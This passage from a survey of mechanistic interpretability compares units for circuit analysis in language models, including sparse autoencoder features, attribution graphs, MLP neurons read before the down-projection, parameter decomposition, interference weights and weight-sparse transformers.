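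*Sparse Feature Circuits* labels features after finding the circuit. The autoencoders had to be trained before the search, but the search used no descriptions of their features. Labelling by hand also limited how much of the circuit the paper could explain. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", it raises the threshold until 86 nodes are left, few enough to label. This smaller circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21, so most of the model's performance on these sentences depends on nodes outside it. Its features still form two sensible routes. One detects the number of the subject and promotes matching verbs. The other uses features that detect the boundary of the relative clause to carry that number to the end of the clause.

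### Attribution graphs

An SAE feature in one layer is usually separated from a feature in a later layer by MLPs. Because MLPs are nonlinear, how the earlier feature influences the later one depends on everything else that is active. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by replacing the MLPs. Their group at Anthropic describes its general approach as first identifying features and then working out the circuits that connect them.

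They trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. With $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the features' activations and the imitated MLP output are

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

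where JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest alone. Without the cross-layer outputs, a property that several MLPs reinforce in turn could appear as a chain of near-identical features, one per layer. A single cross-layer feature can replace the chain.

When the transcoder replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer test model, the model still chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test prompts excluded easy cases, where the original model was more than 80% confident. A 50% match is impressive after replacing every MLP, but it is far too low to explain the original model.

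So for each prompt they build a corrected version. It adds back the transcoder's errors on that prompt and freezes two other sources of nonlinearity: the attention heads' weights on each token and the factors that rescale the residual stream. Everything between one feature and the next is then linear, and the influence of a source $s$ on a target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the linear paths between them. Before its threshold is applied, each feature's activation is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. The result is called an attribution graph. Its nodes are features, input tokens, errors and output logits.

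In one of their examples, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for outputting each word's first letter in the right position, which in turn activate features that promote "DAG". "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the heads attend, which a graph with frozen attention can't explain.

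The corrected version exactly matches the original model's outputs on its prompt, but only because the errors make up the difference. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere. They check their graphs by pushing the original model's activations along a feature's direction and seeing whether later features and outputs change as predicted. The changes were mostly of the kind the graphs predicted, with some deviations.

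Like the earlier feature circuits, these graphs don't depend on descriptions of features until late in the process. The full graph can have millions of edges, so an algorithm removes nodes with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. The algorithm uses only the sizes of influences, not what the features represent. People then examine the hundreds of nodes that remain and group similar ones. So researchers who find features before circuits do much of the describing after they have a circuit.

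In a companion paper, the same group applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The attribution graph had separate groups of features for these steps, including one for Texas, which isn't mentioned in the question. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such features, researchers at Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended work on attribution graphs.

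### Neurons before the down-projection

Training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of compute, and Ameisen and colleagues note that researchers could run the rest of their method on MLP neurons and still learn something useful. They judged the transcoder worth training because its circuits were simpler and easier to interpret. But the main published comparison between feature circuits and neuron circuits had used an unusual definition of a neuron.

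Marks and colleagues called any coordinate of an activation vector a neuron, including coordinates of an MLP's output. Arora and colleagues argue that the MLP's output is the wrong place to look for neurons. A matrix called the down-projection turns the activations of the MLP's hidden neurons into its output, and each column of the matrix is one neuron's value vector. If only one neuron is active, at strength 2, and its value vector is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), the MLP's output is (1, 1, −1, 1). An analyst needs one unit to capture this signal before the down-projection and four units after it. In Llama 3.1 8B the output has 4,096 coordinates, so a single neuron's signal can be spread over thousands of them.

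To find out how much this matters, Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B with the same four kinds of sentence. For each kind, they used 300 singular-plural sentence pairs to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. They tried coordinates and SAE features at several places in the model, ranked the units by their estimated effects, and measured faithfulness and completeness as the circuit grew. Circuits of neurons read before the down-projection were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP-output coordinates with similar scores.

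That brought neurons close to SAE features, though features were still somewhat better. The remaining gap depended on how the researchers estimated effects. They had begun with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over steps between the unit's value in the altered sentence, $v'$, and its value in the original, $v$:

$$(v - v')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{\,v' + \alpha(v-v')}\,d\alpha$$

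They then switched to RelP, a method that needs only one backward pass. The difference is easiest to see with SiLU, the nonlinear function in Llama's MLPs. It multiplies its input $z$ by $s(z)$, a number that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as $z$ increases. At $z = 2$, $s(z)$ is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Setting $z$ to zero would reduce the output to 0, so the correct effect is 1.76.

The gradient at $z = 2$ is 1.09, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives 2.18, which is too high. Integrated gradients approaches 1.76 as the number of steps grows. RelP instead freezes $s(z)$ at 0.88 and multiplies by that constant, which gives 1.76 immediately. A neuron in Llama also multiplies two signals, and crediting each with the full product would count it twice, so RelP halves the credit. RelP isn't exact in a deep network, but Arora and colleagues scored all the resulting circuits on the original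 model, with nothing frozen.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the gap between neurons and features in MLPs closed. The neurons still did well when the search used only the original sentences, without altered partners. Further tests used integrated gradients on Google's Gemma 2 models. Moving the reading point again made circuits about 100 times smaller, and making the autoencoders four times wider didn't noticeably shrink the feature circuits.

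This is strong evidence against assuming that a circuit of neurons must be much larger than a circuit of learned features. Much of the earlier difference came from where researchers read the neurons and how they ranked them. However, the evidence concerns only one grammatical rule, and the circuits contain only MLP neurons, while attention heads still process those neurons' outputs as usual. The connections are also far from sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness, which is too many for anyone to read in a wiring diagram, even though a list of 200 neurons is short.

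### Do the neurons mean anything?

A circuit can be small even if its neurons don't have simple meanings. Arora and colleagues looked at a 500-node circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars have". They used descriptions that a language model had written for every neuron in an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Each neuron has two descriptions because its activation can be positive or negative.

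Some neurons are plainly relevant, such as one that responds to plural nouns in several languages. The relevance of others is less clear. The automatic descriptions of another important neuron mention the token "podem" (Portuguese for "they can") and direct references to objects or concepts. When the researchers read the text that activated it most, they found plural subjects in English on the negative side and, less cleanly, Spanish and Portuguese verbs meaning "can" on the positive side. A third neuron's description is about the word "Times". Cases like this may be due to poor descriptions or to neurons with several unrelated uses, and the table of descriptions isn't enough to tell which.

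They also repeated the question about Dallas with neurons in the instruction-tuned model. Tracing kept 257 neurons, after the researchers excluded 12 that were active on every task. From these they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. The 23 neurons fell into the same six groups as the learned features in Claude: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin".

The match is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers knew the six groups beforehand and left out more than 90% of the neurons. Some of the labels also fit their neurons only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three "say Austin" neurons has a description about words ending in "un".

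Their interventions are better evidence. They multiplied the activations of each group by a constant between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's answer. For five of the six groups, this changed the answer in a way that fitted the group's label. Suppressing "Texas", for example, made the model output the capitals of other states. They chose the constant separately for each group, which made success easier. On a set of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model rank the state above its capital in most cases.

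In this experiment, the neuron descriptions existed before anyone traced the circuit, which reverses the usual order, but the tracing did not use them. The 23 neurons in the published diagram were then selected by their descriptions, so a neuron with a vital role but a poor description would have been left out.

To find meaningful neurons for addition, the researchers instead labelled 10,000 sums by the last digit of the answer. For each digit, they looked for neurons whose contribution to the output distinguished sums with that label from the rest. They found at least one good match for each of the ten digits. This is closer to algorithm-first work, since someone first had to suspect that the model tracks the last digit.

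### What learned features still offer

None of this shows that neurons are as easy to interpret as learned features. Crowdworkers in the study by Marks and colleagues rated features as clearly more interpretable than neurons, and features from circuits as more interpretable than randomly chosen ones. They didn't rate the neurons that Arora and colleagues recommend, so new ratings could narrow the gap, but finding a small circuit of those neurons doesn't show that people would find them easier to interpret.

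The most practical result in favor of features comes from an experiment on a classifier that used a language model to tell professors from nurses. Gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. Marks and colleagues found the features behind its decisions, had a person judge which were irrelevant to profession, and removed them. They then tested the classifier on balanced data, where guessing would give 50% accuracy on gender.

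| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Neurons removed instead | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |

Retraining the classifier after removing the features raised its accuracy on profession to 93.1%. The person who chose the features needed no extra examples to separate gender from profession, and didn't have to know in advance that gender was the problem. But they had to understand each feature, so the circuit would have been little use here without descriptions of its features. The comparison with neurons used the same broad definition of a neuron as before, and nobody seems to have repeated it with neurons from before the down-projection.

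Features also have an advantage outside MLPs. The residual stream and the vectors that attention heads write into it have no privileged basis, so they have nothing that corresponds to the neurons that worked so well for Arora and colleagues. Kissane and colleagues discovered the importance of "and" in the indirect-object task through features of attention outputs, which a search over MLP neurons would not have covered.

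A common benchmark could help compare units more fairly. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) sets up two contests over four tasks and five models. The first compares methods for finding circuits whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, so it doesn't settle whether to use neurons or features. Arora and colleagues entered RelP on Llama 3.1. The score was the average distance of faithfulness from 1 across circuits of different sizes, so lower is better. RelP scored 0.08, against 0.74 for a random choice. A version of ordinary attribution patching also scored 0.08, which suggests that RelP's advantage over simpler methods is smaller for large components.

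The second contest measures how well methods locate a given variable in a model. DAS did best, and SAE features did no better than the raw coordinates of the activations. This is a poor result for SAEs, although the contest suits DAS, which requires the variable to be specified in advance. People use autoencoders largely when they can't name the variable yet, and the contest doesn't test that.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entries using nonlinear functions to find variables made substantial gains in a later competition on the same benchmark. Given Sutter and colleagues' results, these gains may reflect a better description of the model or just a more powerful map.

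### Two dictionaries for one network

The main objection to learned features is that training doesn't determine them uniquely. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" along perpendicular unit vectors $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$. A cat produces the activation $\mathbf{a}$, and a dog produces $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{d}$. An autoencoder could learn either of two sets of features, called dictionaries.

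| Dictionary | Features active for a cat | Features active for a dog | Total strength for a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ | $\mathbf{a}$ at 1 | $\mathbf{a}$ at 1, $\mathbf{d}$ at 1 | 2 |
| $\mathbf{a}$ and $(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{d})/\sqrt{2}$ | $\mathbf{a}$ at 1 | $(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{d})/\sqrt{2}$ at 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both reconstruct every activation perfectly. The second has the lower total strength, so the penalty in training favours it, even though its "animal" feature doesn't activate for dogs. Researchers call this absorption, because the more specific feature takes over part of the general one's role. Larger dictionaries can also split a feature into several narrower ones. Arora and colleagues cite both problems as reasons to prefer neurons.

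The choice of dictionary also changes the circuit. If a later neuron reads only the direction $\mathbf{a}$ and the input is a dog, the first dictionary gives a circuit with an edge from "animal" to this neuron, carrying a signal of 1. The second gives an edge from "dog", where an activation of 1.41 times a weight of 0.71 also gives a signal of 1. The network does the same thing in both cases, but in the first diagram it seems to respond to a general category and in the second to dogs.

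Something like this happens in practice. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a 2025 study by Leask and others which concluded that SAE features are not a unique way to divide up a model's activity. They also cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and others, which compared autoencoders from separate training runs and found that individual features could be unstable while the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. The two dictionaries above likewise contain different features but span the same plane. If this pattern holds widely, a claim that a circuit uses information in a certain subspace is safer than a claim that it contains an edge from one particular feature.

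Neurons avoid the problem, because everyone who downloads a model gets the same ones. That makes results easier to compare, but it doesn't show that neurons are the units the model computes with. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis and to test it by also looking at larger and smaller units. They expect researchers to revise the choice as evidence comes in, and don't prescribe a fixed sequence of steps.

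### Eighteen neurons and one head

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, worked in roughly this way on Pythia-1B, a relative of the model that Marks and colleagues had studied. They first outlined what any mechanism for agreement has to do: store the subject's number, carry it to the position where the verb comes next, and favour the right verb. In "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the mechanism has to carry "plural" past "cabinet".

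They first used DAS and found that a single direction held the subject's number, but that the direction changed from layer to layer as MLPs added information. So they looked for the neurons responsible. They ranked neurons with RelP, added a few they had identified with DAS, and removed those that made no difference. This left ten neurons at the subject, one attention head in layer 13 and eight neurons at the prediction position. The ten at the subject activate strongly for plural nouns, and respond about as much to singular nouns as to words that aren't nouns. Of the eight at the prediction position, some promote the correct verb and others suppress it.

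Without intervention, the log-probability of the correct verb exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.48 on average. When Yao and colleagues replaced the circuit's activations with their average values, the difference fell to 0.76. When they instead used activations from the sentence with the opposite grammatical number, it fell to −2.29, where a full reversal would have given −3.48.

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{3.48 - 0.76}{3.48} \approx 78\% \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{3.48 + 2.29}{3.48 + 3.48} \approx 83\%$$

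Intervening on the same head and all the MLP neurons in the relevant layers and positions gave 83% and 88%, so the circuit does nearly as well with about one six-thousandth as many neurons. The circuit also worked on sentences from Wikipedia, with 73% necessity and 82% sufficiency, but it failed on sentences with an added adverb.

Yao and colleagues say this isn't the whole mechanism. A second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number. They left out the first MLP at the subject because removing it broke the model, and they think it may construct the number signal. They also made several choices by hand, so another team might have produced a somewhat different list.

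Because neurons keep their identity during training, the researchers could follow the circuit as it formed. The model had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, but its circuit kept changing. At step 8,000, reaching 50% on both scores took 42 neurons at the subject, and at step 18,000 it took 21 of those 42. Meanwhile, the head in layer 13 took over carrying the number from two heads in layer 15. Following learned features would have required extra training at each stage, and the features might not have matched between stages.

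DAS found one direction in the head's 256-dimensional output that had about the same effect on agreement as the whole head, with necessity and sufficiency of about 71% each. Intervening on the other 255 dimensions had almost no effect. Described most precisely, this circuit therefore consists of neurons at both ends and a learned direction in between.

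## Can units be defined by the computation they take part in?

An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns its features from one layer's activations, with no information about how later layers use them. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in the post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, argue that this is likely to find the wrong units. They distinguish features of the activations, which capture statistical patterns in a layer, from features of the model, which are the variables the network's computations use. If the two differ, researchers who decompose the activations first and trace connections afterwards may find complicated connections even where the network's computation is simple.

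### Patterns that the network ignores

Suppose a network computes a function of two inputs and treats them as independent, although every pair in the data lies on a complicated curve. The curve still appears in the activations, because activations are transformed data, and an analyst could easily mistake it for something the network has learned. Some evidence suggests that this worry is realistic. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that the usual automatic scores for learned features don't separate trained networks from networks with random weights. A random network has learned nothing, so features that look meaningful there must depend a good deal on the data.

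Sparsity can also be misleading. Suppose a layer represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An autoencoder needs one active feature at a time if it has a feature for each kind of object, but two if it has separate features for colour and shape, so the sparsity penalty favours the object features. If three colours and three shapes could be present together, the penalty would favour separate colour and shape features, because six would be active instead of nine. In both cases the outcome depends on the data and not on what the later layers read.

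A further problem arises because networks often need several neurons to compute one quantity. Chughtai and Bushnaq use ten neurons that together approximate $x^2$, but three are enough to show the difficulty:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2), \quad y = h_1 + 2h_2 + 2h_3$$

The output equals $x^2$ at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and differs from it by at most 0.25 in between. The next layer depends only on the activations' component along (1, 2, 2), so adding (2, −1, 0) to the activations would not change the output. But across those four inputs, the activations vary most along roughly (0.78, 0.57, 0.26), which weights the first neuron most, although the output weights it least. The activations alone do not single out (1, 2, 2).

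Here anyone could find the right direction by looking at the output weights. Finding it is much harder in a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions, each spread over ten neurons, because the directions one function leaves unused overlap with those that other functions use.

Several readers accepted these examples but not the claim in the post's title. The best of their comments on the post compares finding features to translation. If an autoencoder finds "red square" and "red circle", a researcher can add up their effects on a later unit to get the effect of "red". A diagram with both features is more complicated than necessary but still describes the network correctly, and someone who knows which concepts a layer represents understands the network much better than someone looking at raw neurons. Researchers can also change a feature and check whether the output changes,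 which helps them catch patterns that the network ignores.

The post's defenders answered that raw neurons also contain all the right information in an inconvenient form, so the same reply would excuse never decomposing anything. And a researcher who consults later layers to work out which features matter has already gone beyond the activations. This seems right as far as it goes. Activations can suggest good candidates, but they can't settle which candidates the network uses. (The discussion under the post also concedes that the argument isn't decisive.)

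Looking at more layers doesn't automatically help either. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small logical network that computes its output in several steps. Cross-layer transcoders represented this computation as a sum of one-step computations that produced the same behaviour.

Even if the computation determines what counts as a unit, describing the unit still requires data. One commenter pointed out that a person could know every weight of a classifier that separates A from B and still have no idea whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are.

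### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of components, each of which should do one job. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. One component could contain the parts of those neurons' weights that store this fact. Removing that component should not affect how the network handles inputs unrelated to the sky.

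A single small matrix shows the idea:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The input (1, 0) needs only the first component and (0, 1) needs only the second. Two equal halves of the matrix would also add up correctly, but then every input would need both. So the first split is better if inputs usually look like (1, 0) or (0, 1), but another would be better if they usually looked like (1, 1) or (1, −1). Parameter decomposition therefore depends on the data too, but it uses them to identify which weights the network needs.

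The first version of the method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, trains its components as follows.

1. Create a set of components, each as large as the whole network, and train their sum to match the network's weights.
2. For each input, use gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output.
3. Run the network with only the highest-ranked components, and train those to reproduce the original output.
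4. Penalise the active components for complexity, meaning the number of independent directions their matrices use across all layers.

Braun and colleagues tried this on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One stored features in superposition, one computed more functions than it had neurons, and one spread its functions over several layers. The method recovered the mechanisms in all three, with small errors. It needed far too much memory to use on a language model, since every component took as much memory as the whole network.

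Stochastic parameter decomposition, also from 2025, made the components cheaper and the test stricter. It splits each weight matrix into subcomponents of the form $\mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^\top$, which read one direction $\mathbf{v}_c$ and write one direction $\mathbf{u}_c$. A second network, trained alongside, predicts a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent at each token. Then the method removes random amounts of the subcomponents that it has marked as unimportant:

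$$W'(m) = m_\Delta\,\Delta + \sum_c m_c\,\mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

where $\Delta$ is whatever part of the original matrix the subcomponents miss, and $m_\Delta$ can take any value from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 has to stay, while one with importance 0 may be present, absent or anything in between. The output should hardly change in any of these cases.

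To see why the method tests combinations, suppose someone added two useless components to the small example above, one with a 5 in the lower left corner and one with a −5. They cancel, so the matrix stays the same. On the input (1, 0), removing both has no effect, but removing just one shifts the second output by 5. A test that always removed all the unimportant components at once would miss this shift.

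The stochastic method found known mechanisms in toy networks, including an induction head in a small transformer, and other researchers applied it to one layer of GPT-2 small. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody had checked whether the method's components would hold up under the most damaging removals, which random sampling can easily miss. Its own version, adversarial parameter decomposition, searches for those removals by gradient ascent and trains the components to withstand them. It also penalises subcomponents that are important too often, because one subcomponent can sometimes take on two unrelated jobs.

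### A language model in ten thousand pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents across the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices, and training used about 10,000 of these subcomponents. On average, 205 were important at each token.

The table shows how well the model predicted text with different subcomponents in place. The last column gives the fraction of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss (the average penalty for assigning low probability to the right token).

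| What remains of the model | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder $\Delta$ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important subcomponents, and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The gap between losses of 2.94 and 2.71 is larger than it looks, because the model had already reached 2.94 when it was 12% of the way through training. The important subcomponents therefore explain what a much less trained model could do, and perhaps not much of what the model learned later. Bushnaq and colleagues say the only comparable published figure they know of is 10%, for a sparse autoencoder that replaced a single layer of GPT-4, though comparing such different models is risky.

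The components were also less robust than the method intends. When the search for damaging removals ran for 20 steps, the output's KL divergence from the original was 0.83. With 160 steps it was 25, so the predictions no longer resembled the original ones. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is not necessarily desirable, but the claim that unimportant components can be removed in any combination holds only for fairly weak searches.

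Autoencoders and transcoders usually split features more finely when given larger dictionaries. Here the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, but training settled on 6,500 to 7,000 every time. The removal tests discourage finer splitting because if the method replaced one component with many narrow copies and marked only one as important, the tests would keep switching the others back on, and the output would be too large. So these units depend less on how many the researcher makes available.

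In other respects the advantage over transcoders was small. Parameter decomposition gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy when each method used its standard training, but this lead disappeared when both methods used the same training objective. In a test where a language model had to pick out the one text that didn't activate a unit, subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder features, provided the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

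Attention heads seemed to be poor units. Most subcomponents in the attention layers were spread across several heads. In one layer, two subcomponents interacted most strongly over short distances and were active at nearly every token. The pair was largest in the head that mostly attends to the previous token, but it functioned similarly in other heads. A circuit built from whole heads would split this mechanism among several nodes, each also containing parts of other mechanisms.

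The method set the boundaries of these units by what is necessary to produce the network's output, before anyone described them. It still had to assume that each unit has one input direction and one output direction and is rarely important. Bushnaq and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that one must first accept that networks beyond toy examples have such mechanisms.

### Decomposing weights and activations together

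Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, start from neither side. In their method, an encoder turns the activations into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number serves as the activation of one learned feature and as the switch for one weight component. If $g_c$ is 1 when feature $c$ is active and 0 otherwise, the components reconstruct a weight matrix's output as

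$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \sum_c g_c\,(\mathbf{v}_c\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{u}_c$$

Training optimizes the features to reconstruct the activations and the components to reconstruct the matrix's output. The method works on larger models because it checks that output instead of the model's final predictions.

The researchers tested it on one weight matrix in each of three models, the largest of which, Qwen-3-8B, has eight billion parameters. To measure how coherent the components were, they had a language model pick the odd one out of five examples, a task on which random guessing scores 0.2.

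| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint decomposition | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial parameter decomposition | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

On Qwen-3-8B, the joint method's designers also removed the components with the largest estimated effect on a chosen feature. With their method, this edit was 6.7 times as selective as removing random components, but with adversarial decomposition it was no better than random. The designers were testing their own method, and they applied adversarial decomposition to one matrix of a much deeper model than the one it was developed on. The transcoder's score on Qwen suggests that decomposing both sides together isn't always necessary.

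They then decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small and looked for the indirect-object circuit. Inside heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified, they found components for induction, for repeated names and for S-inhibition. Removing one pair of query and key components from an S-inhibition head largely suppressed the attention pattern the head is named for. Some components were too coarse, such as one that represents "token following a name" where the circuit needs "token after John". Knowing where to look also helped the search a good deal.

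Cao and colleagues scaled up their method partly by dropping the requirements that components add up to the original weights and that the unimportant ones be removable in any combination. They tried adding both requirements and got mixed or worse results. But those requirements had tied the components to the network's mechanisms. Half of the training signal rewards reconstructing activations, so a pattern that exists only in the data could still produce a feature and, with it, a weight component. Chughtai and Bushnaq's objection therefore applies to the joint method in a weaker form.

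### Connections that nobody wanted

Even if researchers found exactly the right features, they could still have trouble interpreting the weights between them. When a layer compresses many features into fewer dimensions, it has to compress their connections too. This creates interference weights, which connect features only because their directions overlap.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study the effect with the small networks that first demonstrated superposition. A matrix $W$ compresses the features and $W^\top$ reads them out again, so the weights between features are $U = W^\top W$. For the earlier example of three features in two neurons, this gives

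$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The network is only supposed to copy each feature, which would take ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The six weights of −1/2 serve no purpose and arise because the network has fewer dimensions than features.

More training can't remove such weights. If $n$ features have directions of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, the squares of all the entries of $U$ add up to at least $n^2/d$. The main toy network had 100 features and 20 dimensions, so this sum is at least 500. The diagonal contributes 100, so the other 9,900 entries contribute at least 400, and their typical size is at least 0.2.

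When the researchers trained the network twice from different random starting points, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights were unrelated between runs. In this simple case, an analyst could remove the interference by discarding the small weights. In a second toy network, which did more than copy its inputs, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, as they seem to in real models.

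Olah and colleagues also raise a difficulty for parameter decomposition. Suppose two features point in opposite directions along a single dimension, and the network has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both features. If each doubling had its own component with a weight of 2, the components would sum to 4 instead of 2. One could treat the shared weight as a single component, but that is less natural when two computations share a weight only partly.

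### From "IN" to "utions"

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for the same thing in a real transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder and multiplied out the matrices to get about 331 million weights, one for every pair of units. The units were tokens, positions, learned features and output logits.

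One text in the training data contains the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output raises the logit of "utions". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so whenever the weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. Badly chosen features can't explain this, because the weight connects two tokens, and tokens are clearly defined.

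The researchers scored weights in two ways. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises, on average, when they remove the weight. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(\mathbf{a})\big]$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ lists what the weight adds to each logit, and the variance uses the model's output probabilities $p$. For a weight that affects a single token, this comes to $\tfrac12 p(1-p)a^2$. Adding 2 to the logit of a token with probability 0.0001 gives 0.0002. Adding only 1 to a token with probability 0.3 gives 0.105, about 500 times as much. So a large weight can be nearly irrelevant if other paths have already ruled out its token. The effectiveness of the weight to "utions" was about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead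 of size moved "E" up to second place.

A large weight can also mislead because other inputs cancel its effect. One feature activates on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, and other position inputs that arrive through attention cancel these almost exactly. The most effective inputs were strong negative weights from other blank characters and a weak positive weight from the line break itself. Attention signals that the surrounding text is code, and the negative weights cancel that signal at blank characters that aren't line breaks. For a feature about Chinese text, however, the largest weights already made sense.

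Removing the least effective 70% of all weights raised the loss by 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Even the 85% cut leaves about 50 million weights for a model with fewer than 3 million parameters. Most of the removed weights were not harmful either, since 48% of weights in a random sample helped on average. Keeping 90% of the total help would take about 2.4% of the weights, or eight million, but this estimate ignores what happens when many weights are removed at once.

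Turner and colleagues conclude that cleaning up the weights won't produce a readable model with these units, and that the field needs better units. They suggest that researchers recognise better units by how many of the weights between them can be discarded. Chughtai and Bushnaq similarly defined the features of the model as the units that make the graph of the whole computation as simple as possible.

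### Training a network with few connections

Researchers can also build a network with sparse connections from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was left. The team also kept only one in four activations at each point in the network.

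They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, a pruning algorithm learned which nodes it could mean-ablate while keeping the task loss below 0.15. A node is a neuron, a single coordinate of an attention head's queries, keys or values, or a single coordinate that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight. At the same accuracy, the circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as circuits in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

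One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first step, two neurons in the first MLP read the token that opens the string.

| Token | Neuron that detects quotation marks | Neuron that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Opening double quotation mark | Positive | Positive |
| Opening single quotation mark | Positive | Negative |

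In the second step, one head in a later attention layer uses the first neuron's signal as a key and the second neuron's signal as a value. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quotation mark, where the key is large, and copies the value from there. A positive value raises the logit of the closing double quotation mark, and a negative value raises the logit of the closing single quotation mark.

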